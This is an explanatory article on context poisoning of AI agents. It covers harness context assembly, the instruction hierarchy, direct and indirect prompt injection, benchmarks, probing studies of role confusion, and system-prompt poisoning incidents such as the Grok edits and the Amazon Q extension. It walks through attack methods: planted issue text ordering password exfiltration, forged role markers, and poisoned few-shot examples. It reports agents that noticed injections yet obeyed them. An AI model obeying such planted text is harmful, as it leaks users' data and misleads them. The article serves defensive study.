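# Poisoned context in AI agents: instructions planted in initial prompts, hidden tags and resources

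## What an agent reads before it acts

An AI agent is a language model that works through a task by calling tools to search files, run commands or send messages, and continuing from the results. The software around the model, called the harness, determines what text the model receives at each step. That text, called the context, comes from the company that built the agent, the person using it, and strangers who wrote a tool, a web page or a comment. All of it reaches the model through one channel, so a stranger's sentence arrives in the same form as the developer's rules, and the agent may act on it. Context poisoning means planting instructions or false structure in any part of the context so that the agent departs from its intended behaviour. The planted text is called the payload.

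### One request, followed through

Suppose a developer opens a coding agent in a project folder and types "summarise the open issues in this repository". OpenAI has documented in some detail what happens next in Codex, and Anthropic has done the same for Claude Code.

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the basic cycle. The harness assembles a prompt and sends it to the model, which returns either a final answer or a request to call a tool. If the model requests a tool, the harness runs it, appends the output to the prompt and queries the model again, repeating this until the model returns a final answer. For the request above, the model would probably first call a tool that lists the issues, then open a few of them, then write the summary.

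The developer's request comes late in what the model receives. In Codex, OpenAI's server puts a system message first, then the tool definitions, then the instructions that ship with the harness. Before the request, Codex also adds a description of its sandbox and permissions, any extra instructions from the user's configuration, a block of "user instructions" from several sources, and a note of the working directory. These inputs include AGENTS.md, a file of guidance for coding agents that is stored in the project itself (InfoQ, 2026).

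Claude Code assembles much the same material in a different order. Anthropic's *Explore the context window* gives sizes for this material in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In its illustrative session, the system prompt takes 4,200 tokens, the project's instruction file 1,800 and the agent's saved notes 680. With the smaller items, about 7,850 tokens load before the user types a request, which adds another 45.

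The table lists the main parts, mostly as Claude Code handles them. The order of the second, third and fourth rows varies by harness.

| Part of the context | Where it comes from | Who can write to it | What the user sees | How long it lasts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| System prompt | The harness and the model provider | The vendor; the user or an administrator, through settings | Nothing | The whole session |
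| Tool descriptions | The harness, the provider and any connected tool servers | Whoever maintains each tool or server | Nothing | While the tool stays connected |
| Project file (CLAUDE.md or AGENTS.md) | The project folder | Anyone who can commit to the repository | Nothing at loading, though the user can open the file | Every session, until someone edits the file |
| Memory | A folder on the user's machine | The agent; the user, by editing | Nothing at loading, a short notice when the agent saves a note | Every session, until someone deletes it |
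| User request | The keyboard | The user | All of it | Until the harness condenses the conversation |
| Tool result (here, the issues) | The issue tracker | On a public repository, usually anyone with an account | Often one line | Until the harness condenses the conversation |

A tool description consists of a name, a schema for the arguments and a plain-prose explanation of what the tool does, which the model uses to choose between tools. Many tools come from independent servers through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for offering tools to agents. Bolin notes that such a server can change its list of tools mid-session, and that Codex's sandbox covers only Codex's own shell tool, so MCP tools must enforce their own limits. By default, Claude Code loads only the names of MCP tools at the start and fetches a full description when a task needs it. This shortens the start-up text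 (the third-party text that loads before or with the first request), but the model still reads the description before using the tool.

A team shares the project file through version control, along with the code. Anthropic lets the file import other files, which can import more, up to five levels deep. A later edition of Anthropic's documentation adds that AGENTS.md can load in place of CLAUDE.md. Memory can also include other people's text, even though it stays on one machine and the agent writes it, because the agent draws on what it encountered in earlier sessions.

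The last row of the table includes text that a stranger can write. In Anthropic's example, the agent reads a source file of 2,400 tokens while the terminal shows only one line with the file's name. Similarly, if the agent read an issue, the text written by whoever opened it would enter the agent's context, while the developer would see only a notice that a tool ran.

Codex resends the whole history with each request, so each new prompt begins with an exact copy of the previous one. A payload in the first issue is therefore still present when the model decides what to do after the fifth. When the conversation approaches the model's maximum length, the harness compacts it by replacing the history with a shorter summary. This removes the issue's exact text, although the summary may keep its substance. Claude Code reloads the project file and the memory notes from disk after compaction, so a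 payload in either of those returns intact. Claude Code can also hand part of a job to a subagent, a second model instance with a fresh context. A general-purpose subagent loads its own copy of the project file, including any payload in it.

### Roles, and the authority they are meant to carry

Applications send the context to the model provider as a list of messages, each with a role. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's public account of how its models should behave, defines the role as the source of the message. It lists five roles, which are system (OpenAI), developer (whoever built the application), user, assistant (the model's own output) and tool. Other vendors combine system and developer into one role. The application, not the model, sets each message's role.

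Before the model receives any messages, software converts everything into one sequence of tokens, which at this point are integers that index the model's vocabulary. Role markers, which are special tokens or tags in that sequence, show where each role begins and ends. They only label the text that follows, and the model must have learned to give those labels weight. They can't isolate one role's text from another's the way an operating system can keep one program out of another's memory.

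The instruction hierarchy sets how much weight an agent should give to each text it reads. System text outranks user text, and the agent should treat tool output as information rather than as commands. OpenAI's *Improving instruction hierarchy in frontier LLMs* (2026) gives the order as system > developer > user > tool. The Model Spec is stricter and gives tool output, quoted text and images no authority at all, so the model should ignore any instruction in them unless someone with authority has delegated it. A user can do this by asking the agent to follow the steps on an internal wiki page. Even then, if the page tells the agent to turn off two-factor authentication, OpenAI wants the agent to stop and ask. The request to summarise issues delegates no authority, so under this scheme the agent should treat an order in an issue to send the repository's passwords somewhere only as text to summarise.

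All of this describes intended behavior. OpenAI states in the same document that its production models do not yet fully reflect it, and how models actually judge the source of a text has to be tested separately. Anthropic similarly says that the model in Claude Code treats CLAUDE.md as context and may not follow it, whereas the client program enforces permission settings regardless of what the model does.

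A second difficulty is that a message's role does not reliably show who wrote it, which would be a problem even if models followed the hierarchy perfectly. The Model Spec describes the user role as covering input from end users and also as "a catch-all for data we want to provide to the model". Codex uses it that way for the note on the working directory and for the collected user instructions. Claude Code delivers the project file as a user message immediately after the system prompt, according to Anthropic. A line that a contributor slips into that file therefore has the same rank as the user's own messages. Tool descriptions can rank even higher, because under the Model Spec a system or developer message lists the tools together with their documentation. The hierarchy by itself gives the model little reason to distrust text in either place.

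### Direct injection, indirect injection and context poisoning

The programmer Simon Willison named prompt injection in September 2022 after SQL injection, an older attack in which a database executes text from a web form as a command. *Prompt Injection via Contextual Payloads*, a draft from the software-security foundation OWASP, extends the comparison to agents, with the model in place of the database's interpreter and any text as a possible payload. Later in 2022, Fábio Perez and Ian Ribeiro studied in *Ignore Previous Prompt* how a user's input could make GPT-3 abandon or reveal an application's instructions. In their paper, as in Willison's account, the attacker types into the application. In early 2023, Kai Greshake and colleagues described what they called indirect prompt injection in *Not what you've signed up for*. They planted instructions in material that an application would later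 retrieve, so the person using the application was innocent and often the victim.

The distinction has since acquired a formal statement. Ying, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AgentVisor*, write the agent as a function that produces a tool call from four inputs, which in simplified notation is

T = A(S, U, H, C)

where S is the system instruction, U the user's query, H the history of earlier calls and results, and C content from outside. In direct injection the attacker is the user and adds a payload to U. In indirect injection U is benign and the payload sits in C. In neither case can the attacker touch S. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Who Is Your Agent Serving?*, put the indirect case in terms of authority: the content influences the agent beyond the authority that anyone granted to it. That formulation has the advantage of covering attacks in which the agent does nothing forbidden.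 In their own experiments a seller's product page steers the agent's recommendation, and the user still makes the final choice.

Context poisoning overlaps with these categories but matches neither. The planted issue is a plain case of indirect injection. A third party's tool description or project file also fits the definition, although it loads before the user has asked for anything and often under a more trusted role. Tampering with the system prompt does not fit, because Ying and colleagues assume that S is fixed. An attacker who can rewrite S can put a command among the developer's own instructions. The hierarchy then helps the attacker, because the attack works better the more faithfully the model obeys system text. False structure, such as a forged role marker, can arrive in a web page like any other indirect injection, but it plants a false boundary between roles, and the command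 may come only after it.

### How researchers measure an attack

The usual measure is the attack success rate (ASR), the share of attempts in which the agent does what the attacker specified. It should be reported with benign utility, the share of user tasks the agent completes when there is no attack, and utility under attack, the share it completes when there is one.

Utility matters because attacks with similar success rates can look very different to the person using the agent. Ying and colleagues tested payloads in the direct setting on pairs of ordinary language tasks, with no defence in place. When they simply appended the second task, the ASR was 97.00% and utility was 96.25%, so the agent nearly always did both. A template that combined several tricks had an ASR of 88.26% but a utility of zero. In an indirect attack, the first pattern would be more worrying, since the user gets the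 expected answer and has no reason to look further. Measuring utility also helps identify defences that stop attacks by breaking the agent. In the same paper's indirect tests, one off-the-shelf detector reduced the ASR to zero or nearly zero for most payloads, but it cut benign utility from 85% to 40%.

InjecAgent, by Qiusi Zhan and colleagues, is one of two 2024 benchmarks that supply many of the published figures. In each case, the model receives a user's request, a tool call already made in answer to it, and a tool response containing the attacker's instruction. The benchmark tests whether the model then calls the tool that the attacker wants. Some of the 1,054 cases ask for a harmful action. Others ask for data theft, which takes one call to fetch the data and another to send it. The design needs few resources and is easy to repeat, but it cannot show whether the agent would have come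 across the poisoned text by itself or finished the user's task.

AgentDojo, by Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues, runs whole tasks. Its four simulated environments contain 16 user tasks in banking, 20 in travel, 21 in the messaging service Slack and 40 in an office workspace. The agent chooses its own tool calls, the harness executes them on the environment's data, and the payload sits in data the agent may read during the task. Pairing user tasks with attacker goals gives 629 attack cases. After each run, a program checks separately whether the agent completed the user's task and whether it achieved the attacker's goal. For the request about issues, an InjecAgent-style test would give the model a poisoned list and check its next call, whereas an AgentDojo-style test would let the agent read the tracker itself, then check whether a summary exists and whether any secret data has leaked.

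Even on a single benchmark, the attack success rate can vary widely between payload templates. Ying and colleagues, who studied agents built on GPT-4o and GLM-4.7, ran seven templates on AgentDojo's cases without a defence. Six had success rates between 2.13% and 3.57%, while the seventh, which presents the attacker's task as an important message, reached 45.14%. A test using only the first six would have made these agents seem fairly safe.

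The harness also matters. Wang and colleagues tested the same tasks and the same kind of seller's content in three agent environments, all with GPT-5 as the assistant. They measured how much more often simulated users approved the seller's product than they did with neutral content. The average gain was 77.4 percentage points in one environment, 47.0 in another and 33.7 in the third. The environments differ in how they supply the user's notes and memories to the model, and one sometimes leaves the agent dormant.

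In *The Claws in Plain Sight*, Dong, Lu and colleagues (2026) tested five DeepSeek and Claude configurations on the same 24 sessions, in which a planted memo claimed that a tool call needed the user's personal details. The call included such details in 20.8% to 75.0% of sessions, depending on the configuration. Because each configuration had only 24 sessions, and no policy restricted the details in a quarter of them, the spread between models is more informative than the highest or lowest rate.

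An attacker's chance of success also depends on the number of attempts. If a payload succeeds with probability p on each try, and the tries are independent, the chance of at least one success in k tries is 1 − (1 − p)^k. At 2.78%, the rate Ying and colleagues found for the plainest template on AgentDojo, 25 tries give a chance of about 51%. On a public issue tracker, an attacker can make 25 tries by opening 25 issues. Real tries are not independent, however. The same payload tends to fail against the same model for the same reason, so the formula overstates the risk from repeating it, but an attacker who rewrites the payload after each failure can do better than the formula predicts.

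## Why models obey text from the wrong source

Suppose the agent in the earlier example reads an issue containing an instruction to upload the repository's passwords, and it complies. The model may have mistaken the instruction for one from the user, or it may have identified the issue tracker as the source and complied anyway. Attack success rates can't distinguish these cases because the agent does the same thing in both, so researchers have had to look inside the models.

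Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell argue in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (ICML 2026) that a model obeys a planted instruction because it mistakes the instruction for one from the user, an error they call role confusion. On their account, a model infers who is speaking mainly from cues that an attacker controls, such as style, position and plain claims about the source, and much less from the role marker. It therefore gives text that sounds like a user the user's authority, even when the text is inside a web page.

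### How a role probe works

As a model reads, each of its layers computes a long list of numbers for every token. This list, the hidden state, carries information about the token and its context to the next layer and eventually determines the output. A linear probe is a simple classifier that tests whether hidden states contain a particular piece of information. It gives each possible answer a score, which is a weighted sum of the numbers in the hidden state, and converts the scores into probabilities. For a hidden state h, the probability of role r is

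P(r | h) = exp(w_r · h + b_r) / Σ_s exp(w_s · h + b_s)

where the sum runs over all the roles, and training sets the weights w and the offsets b. The language model itself stays unchanged. A linear probe can do very little computation of its own, so if it identifies the role of text it has never seen, the model must already hold that information in an accessible form.

In ordinary transcripts, user messages have user tags and also read like questions, so a role probe trained on them could learn to spot questions instead of roles. To avoid this, Ye and colleagues took 250 passages of web text for each model and put every passage inside the tags for each of five roles: system, user, reasoning, assistant and tool. Because the words were the same for every role, the probe could only learn how the tags change the hidden states. They also left out the tag tokens and added random filler so that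 the probe couldn't rely on position.

The Userness of a token is the probability, P(user | h), that the probe assigns to the user role given the token's hidden state h. Systemness and Toolness are the corresponding probabilities for the system and tool roles. When researchers write that a model "perceives" text as a user's, they mean that a probe assigns high Userness to the text's tokens.

### Style against tags

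The first test of the probes used a short conversation about growing tomatoes and OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-20b. The user's words averaged 74% Userness with the correct tags in place and 75% with every tag removed. When the entire conversation was wrapped in user tags, including the model's own answers, the probes still gave those answers a 92% probability of being assistant text and only a 1% probability of being user text.

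These probes had been trained only on tags, yet they responded just as strongly to untagged text in the right style. This suggests that the model represents "tagged as user" and "sounds like a user" in much the same way, and that style tends to override the tag when the two conflict.

A larger test more closely resembled an attack on an agent. It used 200 real conversations and measured the user-style text twice, once in its proper tags and once inside tool tags.

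| Model | Userness in user tags | Userness in tool tags | Toolness in tool tags |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | 99.7% | 87.6% | 9.3% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 88.2% | 85.2% | 10.1% |
| Nemotron-3-Nano | 88.1% | 78.7% | 18.2% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 83.6% | 75.7% | 19.5% |

Userness in the third column stayed between 76% and 88%, whereas it would be close to zero if tags determined it. The tool tag lowered Userness by 3 to 12 percentage points, far too little to mark the text as data.

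The test probably overstates how user-like a typical payload looks, because the text around it was also conversation. Across 100 attacks that placed the command inside a web page, the command averaged 51.1% Userness and 32.5% Toolness. The model's hidden states were still closer to "user" than to "tool", but by a much smaller margin than in the test.

### Userness and attack success

If role confusion explains these attacks, commands with higher Userness should succeed more often. Ye and colleagues tested this on an agent built on gpt-oss-20b. The user asked the agent to summarise a Wikipedia article that contained a command to upload a file of simulated credentials. The researchers placed the same command in 212 different templates. Some templates stated in plain words who was speaking, some borrowed headers from other models' chat formats, and the rest varied the formatting or surrounded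 the command with neutral text.

In a sample of 1,000 attempts, Userness was measured on the command alone, leaving out the template. The success rate rose almost steadily from 2% in the group with the lowest Userness to 70% in the group with the highest.

Userness predicted attack success even in a regression that controlled for the role each template claimed. The control matters because templates claiming to come from the user might simply be better attacks, and they made up all of the top 5% by Userness but only 24% of the set. The regression coefficient for Userness was 6.01, which means that a rise of ten percentage points was associated with odds of success about 1.8 times as high. Small differences in spacing or formatting were enough to change both Userness and the success rate.

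Ye and colleagues found a similar pattern with forged reasoning. Text that imitated a model's own thinking sharply raised attack success on six OpenAI models, but most of the gain disappeared when they rewrote the text in a plainer style.

All 1,000 attempts used one model, gpt-oss-20b, which is unusually easy to attack. In a related test of ordinary injections, it complied 26% of the time, while the other models complied 0% to 2% of the time. Nobody has yet shown that Userness predicts success on models that resist nearly every ordinary attempt.

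### Why later text looks less like system text

Style matters less for system text, which has no single recognisable voice. Its position appears to be the strongest cue. Ye and colleagues removed the tags from 200 conversations, shuffled the turns and inserted a real system prompt, with its correct tag, 100 tokens into the sequence. If gpt-oss-20b relied on the tag, Systemness should have risen sharply at that point.

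The untagged text at the beginning approached 100% Systemness, which then fell almost continuously with position. The real system prompt, placed later, scored about 5%. When the system prompt was in its usual place at the start, Systemness still dropped quickly as the text went on.

This could explain why models sometimes follow a user who contradicts the system prompt. In 160 such conflicts, the ratio of Systemness to Userness helped predict which instruction the model would follow. AUROC measures how well a predictor works, as the chance that a randomly chosen positive case scores higher than a randomly chosen negative one. A useless predictor scores 0.5 and a perfect one scores 1. The ratio scored 0.74, compared with 0.59 for the number of tokens alone, so position isn't the whole explanation. The ratio still leaves many cases unexplained.

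For context poisoning, the obvious concern is text loaded at start-up. A third party's tool description loads early, so its position might give it some of the authority of system text. A developer's rule near the end of a long system prompt might lose some authority. Both possibilities are extrapolated from one model and a short prompt. The system prompt in Anthropic's example session is far longer, and vendors train on system prompts in different ways. The paper leaves other models to future work.

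### Does role confusion cause the obedience?

Userness could predict an attack's success without causing it. A template that names the user as the source might raise Userness and, separately, make the command seem more relevant to the task. The second effect alone could explain the success. Ye and colleagues varied the text around the command, so both effects would have changed together. To separate them, researchers need to change the model's hidden state while keeping the text the same.

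Russinovich (2026), in *CounterSteer*, used activation steering, which adds a fixed vector to the model's hidden states or subtracts one as the model reads. On gpt-oss-20b, he confirmed that Userness predicts attack success and found that the direction separating user text from tool text had a causal effect on whether the model followed planted commands. The same kind of direction had no such effect on Qwen3-30B, even though that model had shown 76% Userness for user-style text in tool tags.

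Another kind of direction worked on more models. Russinovich calculated the average difference between a model's hidden states when it followed a planted instruction and when it resisted one. Subtracting this vector reduced obedience on all five models he tested. Adding it instead raised attack success from 13.5% to 55.8% on Llama-3.1-8B and from 62% to 83% on GLM-4.5-Air. Random vectors of the same size never raised attack success. So something in these models' hidden states controls whether they follow planted text, but the role signal seems to be part of it in only some of the models.

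He also found an attack that role confusion over the planted text doesn't explain well. In this attack, the attacker wants the agent to make the call the user asked for, but with a changed argument, such as a different recipient. His probes could not detect the model's decision in the hidden states of the planted text, and could detect it only when the model wrote the argument.

#### Activation patching on agent runs

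Yu, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *Readable Before Actionable*, used activation patching to test what causes a model's actions. In this method, a researcher saves the model's hidden state at a chosen layer and token as it processes one text, then substitutes that state at the corresponding point as the model processes a second text. If the model now acts as it did on the first text, the information at that point affects the action.

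Their study, from October 2026, defines a sentence's role by the user's task instead of by its tag. A sentence is an instruction if the user asks the model to carry it out, and data if the user asks for a summary of it. The researchers trained probes to tell these apart, then tested them on prompts that reversed the link between role and quotation marks. The probes reached an AUROC of 0.924 on Qwen-2.5-7B and 0.918 on Llama-3.1-8B, while a classifier given only surface features such as length and punctuation scored 0.508. Even these fairly small models therefore represent the difference between an instruction to follow and one to summarise, at least when the user's request makes the difference explicit.

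The next step was to see whether this signal affects action. The authors computed a role direction, d, which is a vector of length one pointing from the average "data" state to the average "instruction" state. They then patched only the part of the hidden state that lies along it:

h′ = h + d (d · (h_donor − h))

Here h is the altered state and h_donor is the saved one. In Qwen-2.5-7B, the role patch changed the model's choice between a weather tool and a calculator in 82% to 98% of cases at layers 18 to 22. Patching everything else changed it in 4% to 7%. At layers 8 to 16, the role patch never changed the choice, although probes could already read the role there.

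The test can't establish that role controls action in the later layers. Both prompts were ordinary user requests that differed in the tool they needed, not in role. A "role" direction that switches the model from a calculator to a weather service must affect something besides role, so the paper claims only that the model's choice of tool is sensitive to this direction.

Their experiments on AgentDojo, the benchmark that runs whole agent tasks, are closer to real attacks. They paired runs with the same user task and form of tool output, one in which the agent obeyed the payload and one in which it resisted. They then copied the hidden state at layer 20 of 28, taken just before the agent's next action, from one run into the other. Putting states from hijacked runs into resisted runs raised the attack success rate there to 65.4%. The reverse swap lowered the rate in hijacked runs to 15.2%. Random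 replacements in the resisted runs gave a rate of only about 6%.

Copying a whole hidden state can locate a point where the outcome can still change, but it can't identify what matters there because it copies everything in the state. A further experiment therefore edited the state along single directions, using 240 Slack attacks against Qwen-2.5-7B. Without an edit, 34.6% of the attacks succeeded. Editing along a role direction learned from controlled prompts left the rate at 33.8%, no better than a random direction. Editing along a direction learned from Slack runs in which the model was hijacked and runs in which it resisted cut the rate to 21.2%.

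The result for the role direction is the most informative here because the role signal had some predictive value at that same layer, separating hijacked from resisted AgentDojo runs with an AUROC of 0.727. Editing a signal may therefore make almost no difference even when the signal predicts whether an attack will succeed. This does not refute role confusion, because a direction learned from short prompts may miss how the model represents role during a long task. Qwen-2.5-7B is also older and smaller than the models that Ye and colleagues probed, which range from 20 to 120 billion parameters. Still, a correlation is not enough to show that Userness causes obedience in general.

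The effective directions also transferred poorly between channels, the places outside content comes from. In one version of the test, a direction learned on Slack tasks lowered attack success on Slack from 34.6% to 21.8%, but barely changed it on office-workspace tasks (30.5%, compared with 31.2% without an edit). A direction learned from poisoned memory cut the success of memory attacks from 62.4% to 18.5% but did little against attacks through tool output.

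By contrast, a probe could still read the role after the information identifying the channel was removed, with its AUROC falling only from 0.972 to 0.958. The models seem to represent "instruction" and "data" similarly across channels, but what turns a planted instruction into an action seems to vary by channel. If larger models work the same way, an internal fix tuned on web pages would need retuning for memory. The study's main models have at most 9 billion parameters, and its fixed edit gave no protection against attacks adapted to it.

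### Perceiving a role and disobeying

Role confusion is a failure of perception in which the model represents tool text as user text. A model could also represent the source correctly and obey anyway. There is good evidence that models sometimes register an attack and still carry it out.

In *Your Agentic LLMs Secretly Encode Indirect Prompt-Injection Exposure in Hidden States* (August 2026), Dong, Liu and colleagues trained probes to detect whether an agent's latest tool result contained an injected attack. They labelled each case by whether the attack was present, regardless of whether the agent obeyed it. They tested eight open models, ranging from 2 billion parameters to 2.8 trillion (Kimi-K3). The best probe for each model scored between 0.934 and 0.979 on tasks, attacks and agent instructions that were not in its training data.

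The existing probes also detected the exposure when attacks succeeded. On payloads that the authors found by search and that compromised the models, the probes had AUROCs of 0.999 for Qwen3-8B and 0.992 for Gemma-4-31B. The authors call this a knowledge–action gap.

*Are You Reading the Right Thing?* (Gupta and Tembey, 2026) summarises Qwen3-8B's written reasoning in 634 turns where the agent had met an injection and the probe had flagged it. In 47.0% of these turns, the model explicitly recognised the risk but took an action that did nothing to defend against it. In another 30.9%, it didn't discuss the risk at all. For the first group at least, it is hard to argue that the model failed to notice the risk.

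Gupta and Tembey also ran several kinds of probe on two newer models, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B and Gemma-4-26B-A4B. They used 2,000 attacks per model and separated those that succeeded from those that failed. The table compares their role probe, which measures how much planted text resembles system text, with PIShield, a probe trained only to detect injections. Each figure is the AUROC for telling attacks from harmless prompts.

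| Probe and model | Successful attacks | Failed attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Role probe, Qwen | 0.822 | 0.631 |
| Role probe, Gemma | 0.802 | 0.757 |
| Presence probe, Qwen | 0.637 | 0.898 |
| Presence probe, Gemma | 0.821 | 0.980 |

The role probe was better at identifying successful attacks, and the presence probe was better at identifying failed ones. The role probe's result fits the findings of Ye and colleagues, even though it measures Systemness rather than Userness. A plausible explanation is that models easily recognise and reject blatant injections, while subtler ones influence them without being recognised as much. The evidence for this is still thin, because the researchers deliberately added attacks they had strengthened until they worked, and successful and failed attacks may also differ in wording or length.

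Both failures may occur in the same model, and even in the same attack. Hidden states can indicate that an injection is present while also representing the planted command as coming from the user. Making the source of text clearer should help if the model misidentifies it, but should help less if the model's reasoning flags the risk and it follows the command anyway.

### Recognising a source or a familiar attack

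A model can resist an attack without identifying where the command came from. Ye and colleagues distinguish attack memorisation from role perception, in which the model treats everything on a web page as data and ignores any command there, whatever its wording. A model that relies on memorisation has instead learned that requests to send out a file of passwords, for example, are usually attacks.

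A benchmark made of familiar attacks can't show whether a model has memorised those attacks or recognises that the text comes from the wrong source, because it would refuse in both cases. Attacks with new wording can reveal the difference. Ye and colleagues point to earlier work in which human testers and adaptive attacks reached success rates near 100% against models with almost perfect benchmark scores. They take this, together with their probe results, to mean that current models rely on memorisation.

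That conclusion is probably too strong. The tags in their own experiments did shift Userness a little, and the smaller models that Yu and colleagues studied could distinguish instructions from data without help from formatting. The exposure signal also doesn't depend on particular English phrases. A probe that Dong and colleagues trained only on the English version of AgentDojo scored 0.940 on a Chinese copy they built.

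But a model can detect an attack without perceiving its source. For some models, the best explanation of what Dong and colleagues' probes had picked up was that a tool result appeared to contain malicious instructions. A model could judge that from the command's content alone. A model that did so would have little protection against a planted request that looks harmless, such as the one on the seller's product page in Wang and colleagues' experiments, which only tried to influence a recommendation.

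Memorisation also causes problems when nobody is attacking. A user may have a good reason to ask an agent to upload a configuration file to a backup server. An agent that recognises only the pattern has to treat this request the same way as an identical one on a web page, so it will sometimes refuse its own user.

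## Poisoned system prompts

A command that a stranger plants in an issue or a web page works only if the model misjudges its source or obeys it anyway. Someone who can edit the system prompt avoids this problem because the application delivers their text under the role the model is supposed to trust.

### Ways to reach the prompt

*System Prompt Poisoning* (Li, Guo and Cai, 2025) considers an attacker who can change an application's system prompt but does not control the model or the users' messages. The attacker may get in through a security flaw in the application or through a library it depends on. In one of the paper's examples, a developer builds on the framework LangChain, which relies on a third-party library to manage conversation history, and a flaw in that library exposes the prompt. An attacker on the network between the application and the model provider could also rewrite the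 prompt in transit.

An attacker doesn't need to break into a system if the victim installs the poisoned prompt voluntarily. People download ready-made system prompts from marketplaces such as FlowGPT, much as programmers download code. In *PARASITE*, Pham and Le (2025) study an attacker who uploads a helpful-looking prompt to such a site and waits for people to use it. They tested the idea in controlled experiments, not on a live marketplace.

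Neither paper lists employees among the possible attackers, although the clearest public cases point to insiders. On 14 May 2025, Grok, the chatbot that Elon Musk's company xAI runs on the social network X, began answering unrelated questions with claims about "white genocide" in South Africa. In a statement reprinted in VentureBeat's *Elon Musk's xAI tries to explain Grok's South African race relations freakout*, xAI said that at about 3:15 that morning someone had bypassed its review process and changed the bot's prompt without authorisation, directing it to give a specific response on a political topic. xAI did not name the person or publish the altered text, but it promised checks to stop employees changing the prompt without review. The Decoder's *xAI reverses Grok's prompt changes after racist responses* reports that the company also restored the previous version.

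In a similar incident in February, Grok briefly left out sources that accused Musk and President Trump of spreading misinformation, and an xAI co-founder blamed an employee's unapproved edit to the prompt, according to Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'*. One person could apparently still alter the prompt in May.

In July 2025, an outside attacker got malicious code into an official release of Amazon Q Developer, an AI coding assistant for the editor VS Code. AWS's *Security Update for Amazon Q Developer Extension for Visual Studio Code* (2025) traces the incident to an access token with excessive permissions. According to a companion bulletin (AWS, 2025), the attacker took the token from an automatic build system and used it to commit code to the extension's public repository. The release process then automatically included that code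 in version 1.84.0. AWS found that the code changed nothing in customers' systems because a syntax error had prevented it from running. AWS replaced the credentials and released a clean version.

AWS refers only to "malicious code". Tenable's *CVE-2025-8217* says the code was designed to run Amazon Q's command-line program when the extension started. Nudge Security's *Amazon Q Developer Extension for VS Code compromised with a malicious prompt* (2025) describes the insertion as a prompt with commands to delete the user's files and cloud resources. On that description, the text would probably have reached the agent as a request, leaving its system prompt unchanged. The incident is therefore better evidence of how an attacker could poison a system prompt than of what a poisoned one would do. An attacker with the same access could have edited any system prompt stored in that repository, and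 AWS would have shipped it.

### A definition that covers too much

Li and colleagues give a formal definition. Let s^t be the original system prompt, s^p the altered one, and f(s, x) the model's output for system prompt s and user message x. The alteration counts as system prompt poisoning if there is a non-empty set X of user messages such that

f(s^p, x) ≠ f(s^t, x) for every x in X

Under this definition, the attack persists because a single edit affects the output for every message in X. In the matching definition of prompt injection, the attacker alters one user message and affects one output.

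The definition is too broad because it requires only a difference in output. It would count a developer as poisoning the prompt for adding a line that asks for metric units, or for correcting a mistake. The set X can be as small as a single message. Most deployed models choose their words partly at random, so two runs with the same prompt can produce different outputs.

On 7 July 2025, xAI updated code upstream of Grok, according to a company thread quoted in Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'*. Grok then posted antisemitic remarks. xAI blamed an outdated instruction that had ended up in the system prompt, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI company xAI apologizes "deeply" for Grok's "horrific behavior"*. By xAI's account this was an accident, but it fits the definition as well as the May edit does.

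A definition of a poisoned system prompt has to include what the attacker wants, to separate attacks from accidents and improvements. It could specify a set of target messages and the result the attacker seeks on each, and require that the edit was made without approval from anyone entitled to give it. Under that last condition, a company that deliberately writes a misleading prompt for its own product would not be poisoning it. Users would still be misled, but signatures and access controls can't protect them from the prompt's rightful owner.

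### Instructions and examples that spoil the answers

Li and colleagues tested three ways of altering a prompt. The simplest, which they call brute-force poisoning, adds an instruction that conflicts with the application's purpose. In a tool that scores the mood of sentences, the added line might lower every score by a fixed amount, push the scores in one direction, or make the tool print an error message whatever the user enters.

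The second method adds worked examples with wrong answers. System prompts often include a few sample questions with answers, and models tend to continue the pattern. If the samples label cheerful sentences as negative, the model may label the user's sentences the same way, even without an instruction to do so.

Flawed reasoning can be harder to spot. One of their examples compares 9.7 with 9.8 by treating the digits after the decimal point as whole numbers. The answer, 9.8, is correct, so someone who checked only the answer would approve the example. But the same method would wrongly make 7.18 larger than 7.8, because 18 is greater than 8.

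Their program Auto-SPP uses a helper model to write all three kinds of addition for a given system prompt, then appends the new text to the original. For brute-force poisoning, the helper summarises the prompt's purpose and writes an instruction that contradicts it. For the other two kinds, it identifies the type of task and produces misleading examples, with or without false reasoning. Writing a contrary instruction took about two seconds, compared with roughly four and a half to six minutes for a set of examples.

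The researchers measured the effect on 500 competition mathematics problems from MATH and on HumanEval, a set of short programming tasks. They ran Gemini-2.5-flash with and without its "thinking" mode, in which the model reasons before it answers. The table gives accuracy on MATH when each request was independent and the prompt had the system role.

| Model | Original prompt | Contrary instruction | Wrong examples | Flawed reasoning |
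|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-2.5-flash | 93.2% | 0.8% | 2.4% | 1.8% |
| GPT-5-mini | 91.4% | 3.0% | 2.2% | 3.2% |
| Gemini-2.5-flash, thinking off | 89.6% | 25.2% | 39.4% | 41.0% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 76.4% | 37.4% | 40.6% | 39.2% |

The two Gemini rows are the most useful comparison because both use the same model. With thinking on, its score started slightly higher and ended far lower. Li and colleagues suggest that reasoning models are more likely to follow the malicious logic in a prompt. Thinking may instead make a model better at following any instructions, including instructions to answer incorrectly.

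They also conclude that the attack harms mathematics more than programming, which is true of the two reasoning models but not of GPT-4o-mini. Its success rate on HumanEval fell from 90.2% to 16.5%, a much steeper drop than on MATH. Contrary instructions harmed programming performance more than either kind of example did in all 16 combinations of model and setting.

The older GPT-3.5-turbo appeared to lose much less accuracy than the other models, partly because the paper gives its losses in percentage points and theirs as a share of their original score. A contrary instruction reduced GPT-3.5-turbo's MATH accuracy by 53% of its original score, about the same as the 51% that GPT-4o-mini lost. The false examples did less harm to GPT-3.5-turbo, and in some conversations its score rose after poisoning, once from 21.2% to 26.0%.

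The experiment shows that models current in 2025 would follow destructive text in a prompt almost completely. None of these figures measures how well the attack would escape notice, and users would soon abandon a mathematics assistant that is right less than 1% of the time.

#### Long conversations and reminders

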